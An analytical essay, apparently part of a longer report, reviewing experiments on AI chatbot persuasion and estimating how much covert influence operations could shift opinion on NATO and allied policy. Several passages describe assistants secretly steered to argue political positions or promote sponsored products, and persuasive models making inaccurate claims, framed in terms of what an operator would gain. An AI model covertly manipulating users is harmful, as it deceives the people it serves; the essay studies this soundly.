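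In a hypothetical experiment, 2,000 people rate their support for a military base at 50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half then chat with a bot that argues against the base, and the other half chat with a bot about gardening. Afterwards the first group averages 38 and the second 48. The persuasion effect is 10 points, not 12, because the second group dropped 2 points without hearing any argument. If the averages a month later are 44 and 48, then 4 of the 10 points have lasted.

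Studies report effects in different units, which can make similar results look far apart. Some measure how far people move on a scale of agreement, where a shift of 10 points may mean that many people moved a little without changing sides. Others measure the change in the share of people who support a policy. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured the effect of one conversation both ways. The conversation moved people by about an eighth of the answer scale, or roughly 12 points out of 100, and raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points.

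### Written messages

The first experiments tested short texts like those most known operations publish. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write versions of articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns. American readers found these almost as convincing as the originals, and a person could make them equally convincing by improving the instructions or discarding the weaker drafts. The DCWeekly experiment later produced similar results with a newer model. By 2024, GPT-4 was writing political messages about as persuasive as those of professional consultants, according to a study cited in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024).

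*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared models directly with human persuaders. Models and people persuaded about equally well, with the models ahead by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.09). An older and broader review by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found no difference in effects on attitudes across 121 experiments.

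The results behind the average of 0.02 vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of this variation reflects real differences between the studies, such as whether people read a text or held a conversation. With only 12 estimates, they could not reliably tell which differences mattered. Their search ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two of the 12 estimates are based on how effective readers found a message, which is a doubtful substitute for measuring whether they changed their minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that people can like a message more without moving towards its view.

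The experiments on written propaganda, like the leaked price lists and rewritten news sites, support the conclusion that a model saves an operator money and time, but its articles are only about as persuasive as a competent writer's.

### Tailoring to the individual

Tailoring messages to particular groups or people, a practice called microtargeting, seemed the obvious way for AI to do better than that. Campaigns have long done this, but *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains that profiling each person and writing for them made it expensive, a limit language models could remove. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, warned of a "manipulation machine" that would match political advertisements to readers' personalities without human help.

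The measured gains from tailoring messages to individuals are small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested three methods. They told the model what the participant thought and why, trained it on conversations labelled with people's age, gender and politics, or used such data to pick the most promising reply. The average gain was 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

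These experiments gave a model a few facts about a stranger. None of them measured the trust between people who already knew each other, which the Iranian opposition network relied on when it used Claude to impersonate an activist.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conversation increases persuasion much more than tailoring does. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52 percent more persuasive. Smaller studies, including Argyle's, had found no clear advantage for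 conversation.

To compare strategies, the researchers randomly assigned the models different advice. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, while one told only to be persuasive moved them by 8.3. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique that draws out a person's own experiences, both did worse than no advice. Across the conditions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

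Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Another model, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 percent. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

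The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A large Llama model explicitly told to invent information made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. An operator running a wedge operation therefore loses little by keeping to the truth when there is a real grievance to work with.

Operators don't need a leading company's model either. The researchers had an open-weight Llama model, small enough to run on a laptop, draft at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

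Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. They tested the same instruction to rely on information and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. In their conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion, while urging people to take a concrete action had a strong one. Those associations may reflect reverse causation, since a model may suggest calling a senator because the listener already seems to agree. But the instruction was assigned at random, so reverse causation can't explain the disagreement about its effect. Facts help some models on some issues, and nobody has yet found an approach that works for all of them.

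### Elections and campaign advertisements

Chatbots change voters' views of candidates less than their views of policies, at least when voters know the candidates well. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report an effect of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which lasted a month. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and that opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points before those countries' 2025 elections.

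The largest shift came among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject few of them are likely to have argued about for years. Scientific American reports samples of about 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, so the Massachusetts estimate is the least precise of the four. Still, the pattern supports the idea that an operator would find it easier to change opinions about an obscure treaty than about a famous politician. It doesn't explain why Canadians and Poles shifted more than Americans, since all three groups were choosing between well-known candidates.

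Chatbots had more effect when they argued against a person's preferred candidate than when they argued for that candidate, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). This may be partly because committed supporters have little room left to move up the scale. Even so, the finding is unfavorable for wedge operations, many of which try to harden the views of people who already hold a grievance. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates also made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

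In August 2025, Chen and colleagues assigned American participants to watch a 30-to-60-second video advertisement from a real campaign or to chat with one of four models. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to display, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate of its effect from an earlier experiment, which was 5.9 points. In November they ran a second experiment without a video, using Grok 4 again and three newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest. The models refused the task only once across thousands of conversations.

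The chatbots outperformed the videos partly because the conversations took longer. A typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the model, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. The videos' 13.5-point effect is itself much larger than that of political advertising in real campaigns, which Vargiu and Nai estimate shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Policy opinions are easier to change than votes, but a gap this large suggests that the survey setting inflates the effects of both chatbots and videos. Chen's team also measured the effects immediately after the message, when they are largest.

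### Champions, canvassers and the speed of typing

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, British participants held 18,978 text conversations with either a model or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well.

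| Persuader | Effect on agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

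The gap finally closed when the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed. The models normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

A covert operator would face the same limit, because an account posing as a fisherman on Miyako would give itself away if it answered a neighbour with 300 words in under a second. The coached debaters' 9.7 points is therefore a better guide to how persuasive a hidden persona would be than the models' 13. A persona that persuasive would still be a remarkable asset, because a state can recruit very few world-class debaters but could run thousands of slow chatbots.

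The AI also increased charitable giving. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. These are small sums, and it is easier to encourage people to give to a children's charity than to join a protest. The researchers also note earlier evidence that conversations full of information are better at changing opinions than at producing political action.

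Most of these effects faded over time. When the team questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants had a second chance to donate, after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. In the one-month results, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. Together, these findings suggest that an operator who wants to influence a vote would have to reach people shortly before it or contact them repeatedly.

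### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these studies, people discussed a political question because a researcher had asked them to. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion on people who were using an AI assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 users at random. For 1,422 of them, the assistant began quietly arguing against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It was meant to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation. The others kept an ordinary assistant, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

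Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In votes for a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The interval for the hidden campaign's effect on votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it may have had no effect on that measure. The broader index of three questions gives slightly firmer evidence of a small effect.

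Much of the problem was reaching the targeted users. The researchers chose basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, yet after five weeks only a third of the targeted users had seen it mentioned. The team then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to the assistant. Even then, the argument appeared in only about 3.4 percent of the users' conversations, and 40 percent of the users never encountered it. Immigration would have offered even fewer openings, since it came up in 0.3 percent of conversations.

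But lack of exposure doesn't explain the whole result. The researchers estimated the effect on people who did receive a hidden argument at 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is a weak form of persuasion, and the sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. The effect also seems to have faded quickly, because it was larger among people who had an opening for a hidden conversation in the day before the final survey. That comparison is only suggestive, since those people weren't randomly assigned.

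Users with the altered assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not use it less during the study or report trusting it less.

This study is the closest test so far of a hidden operation because it includes the step that other experiments skip, getting the target's attention. A persuader who conceals a motive has to wait for that attention and can't press the point without arousing suspicion. The study counts everyone the campaign targeted, including people it never reached. An operator's superiors should judge a real campaign the same way.

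The experiment still differs from a real operation in several ways, some of which would make a real operation more persuasive and others less. The researchers paid people to keep using the assistant, warned them beforehand that they might see persuasive information, and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views. An operation that took up immigration would meet more resistance. However, an inauthentic account can join a group where residents already complain about electricity bills instead of waiting for somebody to mention them. It can also argue at length, and several accounts can appear to agree with each other, whereas the assistant was a single voice with no stake in the dispute. The people running the campaign also controlled the assistant, but a foreign state usually has no control over the chatbots that another country's voters use.

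Hidden steering can work much better when people have come for advice on the choice the persuader wants to influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 readers to choose an e-book, after secretly marking a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page, 22.4 percent picked a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 percent of those who used a chatbot that promoted those titles. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the figure fell to 40.7 percent, and few readers could tell which books it had promoted.

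The figures don't carry over to politics, because most people care less about which novel they read next than about whether foreign troops should be stationed nearby. But the study shows that concealed persuasion can still work when the subject is already under discussion. The political equivalent would be a voter asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar treaty. To influence that voter, an operator would first have to get its material into the chatbot's answer.

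### From a paid survey to a real dispute

The experiments with large effects share conditions that an operator would struggle to reproduce.

| Form of contact | Participants | Measure | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about British policy issues, 2024–25 | 76,977 | Agreement, 0–100 | 9.4 | 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Chat about Harris and Trump, 2024 | 2,306 | Preference, 0–100 | 2 to 3 | About a third left after a month |
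| Chat about immigration or the minimum wage, August 2025 | 12,988, including control groups | Share holding the view | 20 and 14 percentage points | Not measured |
| Chat about British policy issues, 2025–26 | 4,055, including those who talked to people | Agreement, 0–100 | About 13 | 1.9 after five to ten months |
| One open chat about basic income, 2026 | 1,406, including the control group | Share holding the view | 21 percentage points | Not measured |
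| Eight weeks of hidden argument about basic income, 2026 | 2,566, including control groups | Share holding the view | 1 percentage point | Not measured |

Payment explains some, but not all, of the attention participants gave in these studies. In the 2025 British experiments, people could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. They had, however, already agreed to take part in a survey. Velez's team emailed 4.97 million voters to recruit users, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. People who would never sign up for such a study may also be harder to draw into a conversation with a stranger online.

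The size of the effect also seems to depend on who takes part. Before their main study, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid survey participants. Those conversations moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among the voters they later recruited by email. The two tests were not identical, but much of the research on AI persuasion relies on Prolific and may therefore overstate the effect on the wider public.

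The experiments also leave out opposing arguments. The model talks alone with a willing participant, and the researchers ask for the participant's opinion before he or she can hear objections from a spouse, a newspaper or a rival campaigner. In Alberta or Okinawa, people hear the other side every day. Some of the decay in the persuasive effect over the following months probably reflects such ordinary arguments, although people also forget.

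Conversation would be a slow way to swing a large vote. Reversing Alberta's referendum would have meant changing about 518,000 votes. If every conversation worked as well as the open ones about basic income, with a net gain of 21 people in every hundred, an operator would have needed about 2.5 million conversations, more than the roughly 2.08 million valid votes cast. A contest decided by a few thousand votes would require far fewer.

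### What a real operation might add

Real operators might also have advantages that no laboratory gave its chatbots, such as persistence. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued that an AI system never tires, costs little to run and can return to a person as often as it likes. The hidden campaign about basic income is the only one of these experiments that lasted for weeks, and its effect did not visibly grow. But it barely tested heavy repetition, because the targeted users averaged between two and three relevant conversations in two months. Users with more of these conversations were no more persuaded than the rest, but the difference was only a brief mention or two. It is unknown whether fifty conversations with the same friendly account would persuade people more than a few do.

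A trusted local identity might help more. Everyone in the contest with debaters and canvassers was talking to a stranger, but Hackenburg et al. (2026) cite evidence that text messages between friends can be unusually effective. An operator who spent months building a persona, or who impersonated a real person, might gain some of that effect. But building trust takes time, and each relationship exposes the operation to someone who may become suspicious. The same evidence also favours an alliance's defenders, because real friends and neighbours can argue against the persona.

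True grievances give an operator plenty of facts to cite, and the British results suggest that persuasion depends on facts. But local campaigners can cite the same facts, and people who live with a problem tend to know them already. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. A resident who has complained about aircraft noise for twenty years has probably heard most of what a chatbot could say about it. A voter in another allied country who has never thought about the base may be easier to persuade, but has less reason to listen.

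These advantages are plausible and mostly untested. The 1-point result is the better guide to an operation that scatters posts or remarks across a whole population, because most people will never notice them. The effect on the few people who willingly talk to a false persona at length could be closer to that of the open conversations, at least for a while. Operations aimed at small, chosen audiences, like those Anthropic found in its UAE and Iranian cases, therefore deserve more concern than their Breakout Scale ratings suggest.

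### Agreement, anger and mistrust

A wedge operation can succeed without winning an argument, by making people angry at an ally or convincing them that the ally won't keep its word. Experiments on AI persuasion seldom measure either effect. The studies pooled by Hölbling and colleagues measured changes of attitude, support for a policy, intentions, compliance and ratings of the message, but not anger or mistrust. The 2025 British experiments covered issues that included foreign policy and defence, but participants rated their agreement with a statement. In Canada and Poland, Lin's team asked about candidates, not about the United States or the European Union. Chen and colleagues name political polarisation and the flooding of social media with AI content as risks that their experiments did not test.

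The omission matters because feelings about opponents can change even when opinions do not. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy. If a tool can improve relations without changing opinions, a hostile tool might damage relations in the same way. An experiment that measured only agreement would show no effect.

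In the worked example of an alliance under strain, a government's decision depended on how much it trusted its partner and how much staying would hurt it at home. Measuring a chatbot's effect on support for basic income or a minimum wage doesn't show how a chatbot would affect either of these. In a closer test, researchers would ask citizens of one ally whether they expect another to honour its commitments, and how angry they are about a dispute between the two countries, before and after they encounter an AI posing as a local person. They would have to follow participants for months and let other people reply to the AI. They would also need to justify deliberately stirring up hostility among participants, which may be one reason such experiments are rare.

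## From changed opinions to changed alliance policy

Ministers and parliaments set alliance policy, so a change in public opinion matters only if it affects what they decide. Sometimes it clearly does, but governments have also kept unpopular commitments for years.

### Who follows whom

Politicians take public opinion on security into account, at least when someone tells them what it is. In an experiment published in 2020, the political scientists Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a hypothetical military crisis, and randomly varied what the members were told about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it, and they thought that defying the public would have serious consequences for them. Because the experiment changed the members' choices without changing voters' opinions,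 it fits the version of reflexive control in which an operator misleads officials about what voters want.

A hypothetical crisis leaves out the pressure to keep promises to allies, which was strong during NATO's war in Afghanistan. Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, found in 2010 that the war was unpopular in most participating countries, yet few governments had pulled out. She attributed this to agreement among political elites. If all the main parties support a mission, voters who dislike it have no major party to turn to. In the Netherlands that agreement broke down in February 2010, when the Labour Party left the governing coalition rather than extend the Dutch mission in Uruzgan province. The government fell, and the mission ended that August.

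Voters also take their lead from politicians. Spain's Socialists had opposed joining NATO, but in office their leader, Felipe González, changed his mind and called a referendum on staying in. Polls suggested he would lose. He campaigned for membership, and in March 1986 about 57 percent of those who voted yes or no chose to remain.

Something similar may be happening among American Republicans. *NATO Disapproval Hits Record High in New Survey as Alliance Shows Cracks* (2026) reports that 38 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents think the United States benefits at least a fair amount from NATO, down from 49 percent in 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Democrats' answers have been relatively stable for five years. Both groups lived through the same world events, so President Trump's attacks on the alliance are a likely reason for the difference. The Annenberg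 Public Policy Center (2026) found that Republicans who mainly support Trump and those who mainly support the party differ significantly on NATO, though these subgroups were small. People who already disliked the alliance may also have been more inclined to support Trump.

If voters follow leaders this closely, an operator would gain more from one sympathetic party leader than from thousands of posts. It would also be hard to tell afterwards whether the leader or the posts had changed opinion, because polls measure the change but not its cause.

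### Showing Americans a Russian broadcaster

Most persuasion experiments ask about domestic policies or candidates. *Questioning More* (Carter and Carter, 2021) tested something closer to alliance policy: how content from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, affected Americans' views of their country's role in the world. Exposure to RT raised support for giving up America's role as a cooperative global leader by 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect held among supporters of both parties, across different measures of opinion, and even when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT. Exposure did not change respondents' views of American domestic politics or of the Russian government.

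Carter and Carter argue that foreign propaganda works better on foreign affairs than on conditions at home. A study of Kyrgyzstan supports this. The Information Professionals Association's *Russian propaganda isn't as effective as you may think* reports that people there who often watched Russian television were more likely to blame the West for the conflict in Ukraine. Watching it did not change their opinion of Russia's social protections, which many knew about from working in Russia or from relatives who had worked there.

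A wedge operation usually links a subject people know well to one they don't. Residents near a base can judge the aircraft noise for themselves, but few can judge whether an ally would defend them. On this evidence, an operator would have more success with claims about the ally than about the noise.

The finding on disclosure seems to conflict with *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020). In that study, a label naming RT's owner could offset the effect of RT's election misinformation, provided that the platform placed the label where users could not miss it. The two studies tested different material, which may explain the difference. Moscow's funding of a report is a good reason to doubt its factual claims about an election, but a weaker reason to reject an argument that America does too much abroad, which many Americans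 also make.

The experiment has limits as a guide to policy. It showed participants RT, but few Americans chose to watch the channel, and RT's American branch closed in March 2022 after distributors dropped it. Wanting a smaller role for the United States also does not necessarily mean wanting it to leave a particular alliance. In 2026, 68 percent of Americans said the country should maintain or increase its commitment to NATO, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Strong Bipartisan Support for NATO Ahead of 2026 Summit* (2026).

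### Reach times effect

A persuasion effect applies only to the people a message reaches. The effect on a whole country is therefore roughly

national shift = share of adults reached × persuasion effect.

The table assumes a country of 10 million adults. The 1-point and 21-point effects come from the basic-income experiment by Velez and colleagues, and the 10-point effect is the lower end of the RT result.

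| Share reached | Persuasion effect | National shift | Net number of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 0.05 points | 5,000 |
| 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points | 50,000 |
| 5% | 21 points | 1.05 points | 105,000 |
| 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 50,000 |

The first row slightly underestimates the national shift, because the 1-point average includes people the hidden argument never reached. Doubling the effect to allow for them would give a national shift of 0.1 points.

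The third row is much too optimistic for most operations because an operator would need half a million people to willingly discuss the issue with a chatbot, not just see a post about it. The effect would also fade. If 40 percent of it remained after a month, as in the British experiments, the shift would fall from 1.05 points to about 0.4.

The formula assumes that the people reached are typical of the country. If most of them already agree with the message, as was probably true of the strong Republicans who saw most of the Russian posts in 2016, fewer people are left to persuade. The formula also leaves out conversations with friends, which could spread the effect, and opposing arguments, which could cancel it.

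### Where a small shift can be enough

In a referendum, each voter who switches from the winning side to the losing side narrows the gap by two votes. A shift of 1.05 points would reverse any result decided by less than 2.1 points, and a shift of 0.05 points would reverse one decided by less than 0.1 points. If 3 million people voted, those margins would be 63,000 and 3,000 votes. Leave won Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership by 3.8 points, so even the larger shift would not have reversed the result.

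Some contests depend on a threshold instead. In April 2016, 61 percent of Dutch voters rejected an EU association agreement with Ukraine, and the result counted only because turnout was 32 percent, just above the required 30. The referendum delayed the agreement, but the Netherlands ratified the unchanged text in 2017, after EU leaders adopted a separate decision in December 2016 on how to interpret it.

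Germany came close to a larger upset in February 2025. The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, a party that opposed sending weapons to Ukraine, won 4.98 percent of the vote, fewer than 10,000 votes short of the 5 percent it needed to enter parliament. Had it succeeded, Friedrich Merz's coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats would have lacked a majority. A national shift of 0.05 percentage points toward the party, about 25,000 votes, would have been more than enough. Russian operators had good reason to want the party in parliament, but they did not manage to get it the votes it needed.

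Parliamentary votes can be even closer. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted on whether to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey. Members voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 abstained, and the motion fell three votes short of the majority it needed. Most Turks opposed the war, so public opinion probably did affect this decision.

Unanimity rules let a single government block a decision. NATO decides by consensus, and Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's membership until early 2024. Suppose that each of 32 governments has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing a proposal. The chance that at least one refuses is then 48 percent, so new decisions are difficult even when nobody interferes. If an operation raises the chance in one country from 2 to 10 percent, the overall chance of a refusal rises only to 52 percent.

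A veto is better at stopping new policies than at ending old ones. One government can keep a new member out of NATO, but it cannot cancel the treaty for the others. EU sanctions on Russia are more vulnerable to a veto because member states have had to renew them unanimously at regular intervals. Governments can sometimes get around a veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a case in which 25 of the 27 EU member states went ahead without the other two and signed a statement that called Russia's war an existential challenge for the EU and reaffirmed the case for enlargement.

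An operator can also concentrate on a minority. If the 5 percent of adults in the third row of the table all live in one province, the national shift is still about one point, but opinion in the province moves by 21 points, enough to decide most local elections. Okinawa's experience suggests that the effect on alliance policy would still be limited, since a national government can resist a hostile governor for years.

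All these openings are easier to find afterwards than in advance. An operator who wanted to exploit the German result would have had to know which party would finish just below 5 percent. In a contest that close, bad weather or a poor television debate could also have decided the result.

### Support for NATO, trust in Washington

Between 2022 and 2026, public trust in the United States fell sharply across most of the alliance, while support for NATO changed little. NATO's polling covers only the start of this period. NATO (2024) surveyed 31,386 people across all 32 member states, and 70 percent would have voted to stay in the alliance, the same share as in 2023. That was still the newest survey listed by NATO (2025) in May 2025, and the alliance's annual report for 2025 has no chapter on public opinion.

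A shift of one point would also be hard to detect, because NATO's earlier results varied by much more than that from one survey to the next. The share who would vote to stay was 71 percent in one survey in 2021, 62 percent in the next, and about 70 percent in 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine helps to explain the rise but not the fall before it.

Pew Research Center's *NATO Gets High Marks From Member States* (2026) found that a median of 65 percent of adults in 13 member states had a favourable view of the alliance. Between 2025 and 2026, favourable views fell by 7 points in France, 6 in Italy and 3 in the United States, but rose by 8 in Greece. *Views of NATO* (Fagan, Gubbala and Poushter, 2025) reported that majorities in 10 of the 13 countries had a favourable view in 2025. The number fell to nine in 2026 because France slipped to 49 percent.

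The table combines Pew's figures on the alliance with its figures on American reliability. These figures appear in Smeltz's *Transatlantic Publics Lose Confidence That Allies Will Help in Event of Attack* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026).

| Country | US is a reliable partner, 2022 | US is a reliable partner, 2026 | Favourable view of NATO, 2026 |
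|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 83% | 35% | 67% |
| Sweden | 83% | 31% | 74% |
| Netherlands | 88% | 41% | 65% |
| Germany | 83% | 39% | 73% |
| United Kingdom | 82% | 49% | 68% |
| Italy | 73% | 34% | 57% |
| France | 62% | 27% | 49% |
| Spain | 68% | 31% | 44% |
| Poland | 85% | 57% | 78% |
| Hungary | 59% | 65% | 72% |

Germans' faith in American reliability fell by 44 points while their opinion of NATO stayed near its highest level in two decades. Many Europeans evidently distinguish the alliance from the US government. *Home alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) found the same pattern in a poll of 19,481 people in 15 countries for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. In May 2026 only 11 percent regarded the United States as an ally. But half still called it a "necessary partner", and just 29 percent thought replacing NATO with a European organisation would be a good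 idea.

Americans' trust in their European allies has also fallen. According to Smeltz, 62 percent of Americans in 2025 expected those allies to help defend the United States if it were attacked, compared with 47 percent a year later. In the simple model of an alliance under strain, both governments would now be closer to the level of trust at which they leave. But the polls measure citizens' trust, and ministers with access to each other's plans may have more confidence or less.

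### Greenland, tariffs and covert operations

Washington's open conduct explains most of the fall in trust better than any covert operation could. When ECFR asked the same question in November 2025, before the American posturing over Greenland at the start of 2026 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, 2026), 16 percent called the United States an ally. The share fell by 5 points over the next six months.

Those months also included the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February, pressure on Ukraine and the announcement that some US troops would leave Europe, so Greenland does not account for all 5 points. But half of Germans and 57 percent of Canadians already considered the United States an unreliable ally more than two weeks before the war began, according to a Politico poll that European Pravda's *Poll* (2026) reported on 12 February. The war probably added to the damage. Pew's statistical analysis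 suggests that views of the United States worsened in some countries as the fighting continued during the interview period.

Canadian opinion of the United States fell earlier. The share of Canadians with a favourable view dropped from 54 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025, the year Trump returned to office, imposed tariffs and talked of annexing Canada. In 2026 it was 33 percent, according to SaskNow's *Fewer Canadians see U.S. as ‘reliable' as global confidence in Washington sags* (2026). The Greenland dispute and the Iran war therefore made almost no further difference, perhaps because most Canadians who could turn against the United States had already done so. Only 17 percent of Canadians and 8 percent of Germans approved of Trump's handling of tariffs. This makes the tariffs a plausible cause of the decline, though it does not measure how much they changed people's views of America.

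A covert operation could hardly produce changes this large. An operation that reached 5 percent of Europeans would have to convert all of them to cause the 5-point fall ECFR reported. One that shifted opinion by 1 point among the people it reached would cause only a fifth of that fall, even if it reached every adult in Europe. Kobzová and Zerka list American actions as the background to the decline, and Smeltz also points to the Trump administration's policies. None of them attributes any of the decline to a covert operation.

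Greenland allows an unusually direct comparison between covert influence and a leader's public statements, because covert operators had exploited the same issue. The forged letter of 2019 attracted little notice and changed no government's policy, whereas a president's public demand for the island was news across Europe. People also had better reason to take the demand seriously, since a president's threats are evidence of what he might do. Danes can lose trust in an ally that claims part of their kingdom without anyone deceiving them.

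These surveys cannot rule out a small contribution from covert influence operations. An operation may amplify a quarrel that a government has started, and readers of a poll would then attribute the whole change in opinion to the quarrel. Still, the allies' own leaders have done far more measurable harm to trust within NATO than any known influence operation.

### Mistrust, distraction and influence on elites

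Many analysts would object that average opinion is the wrong thing to measure. The Moscow Times (2014) made an early version of this argument after Russia annexed Crimea, writing that Moscow's goal in countries with free media was to create confusion and doubt, and so prevent "a coordinated and resolute response from the West". Such an operation could succeed without making anyone more favourable to Russia. It might also push left and right in opposite directions, leaving the national average unchanged.

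*Russian Propaganda Hits its Mark* tested real Russian content in a randomised trial and found that it drew strong partisan reactions from Americans. Some groups of participants also found it likeable and worth sharing. However, a strong reaction to a meme is different from a lasting dislike of other people, and several more steps would have to follow before hostility between American parties led the United States to break a promise to an ally.

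Europeans most mistrust the United States, the one ally that openly threatened the others. If operations were spreading general mistrust among allies, Europeans should also have lost faith in each other, since France, Germany and the Baltic states have all been targets of Storm-1516. Yet in a YouGov survey, the share expecting help from NATO allies other than the United States ranged from 56 percent in Poland to 76 percent in Germany and Britain, while only 32 percent of Germans expected American help. ECFR found confidence in European neighbours even among supporters of France's National Rally and the Sweden Democrats. These are single surveys, so trust between Europeans could have been higher before.

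There is better evidence that operations occupy officials and journalists. Bolivia's government had to deny a fake recording, and a Polish deputy minister went to the European Commission about the videos calling for an EU exit. Reason (2023) mocks a similar case from the 2022 American midterms, in which a New York Times reporter warned of Russian trolls. His chief example was a user of the social network Gab whose recent post had drawn 43 responses and 64 reposts. He wrote that such efforts showed "how vulnerable the American political system remains to foreign manipulation". However, nobody has shown that an allied government made a worse decision because its officials were busy with denials.

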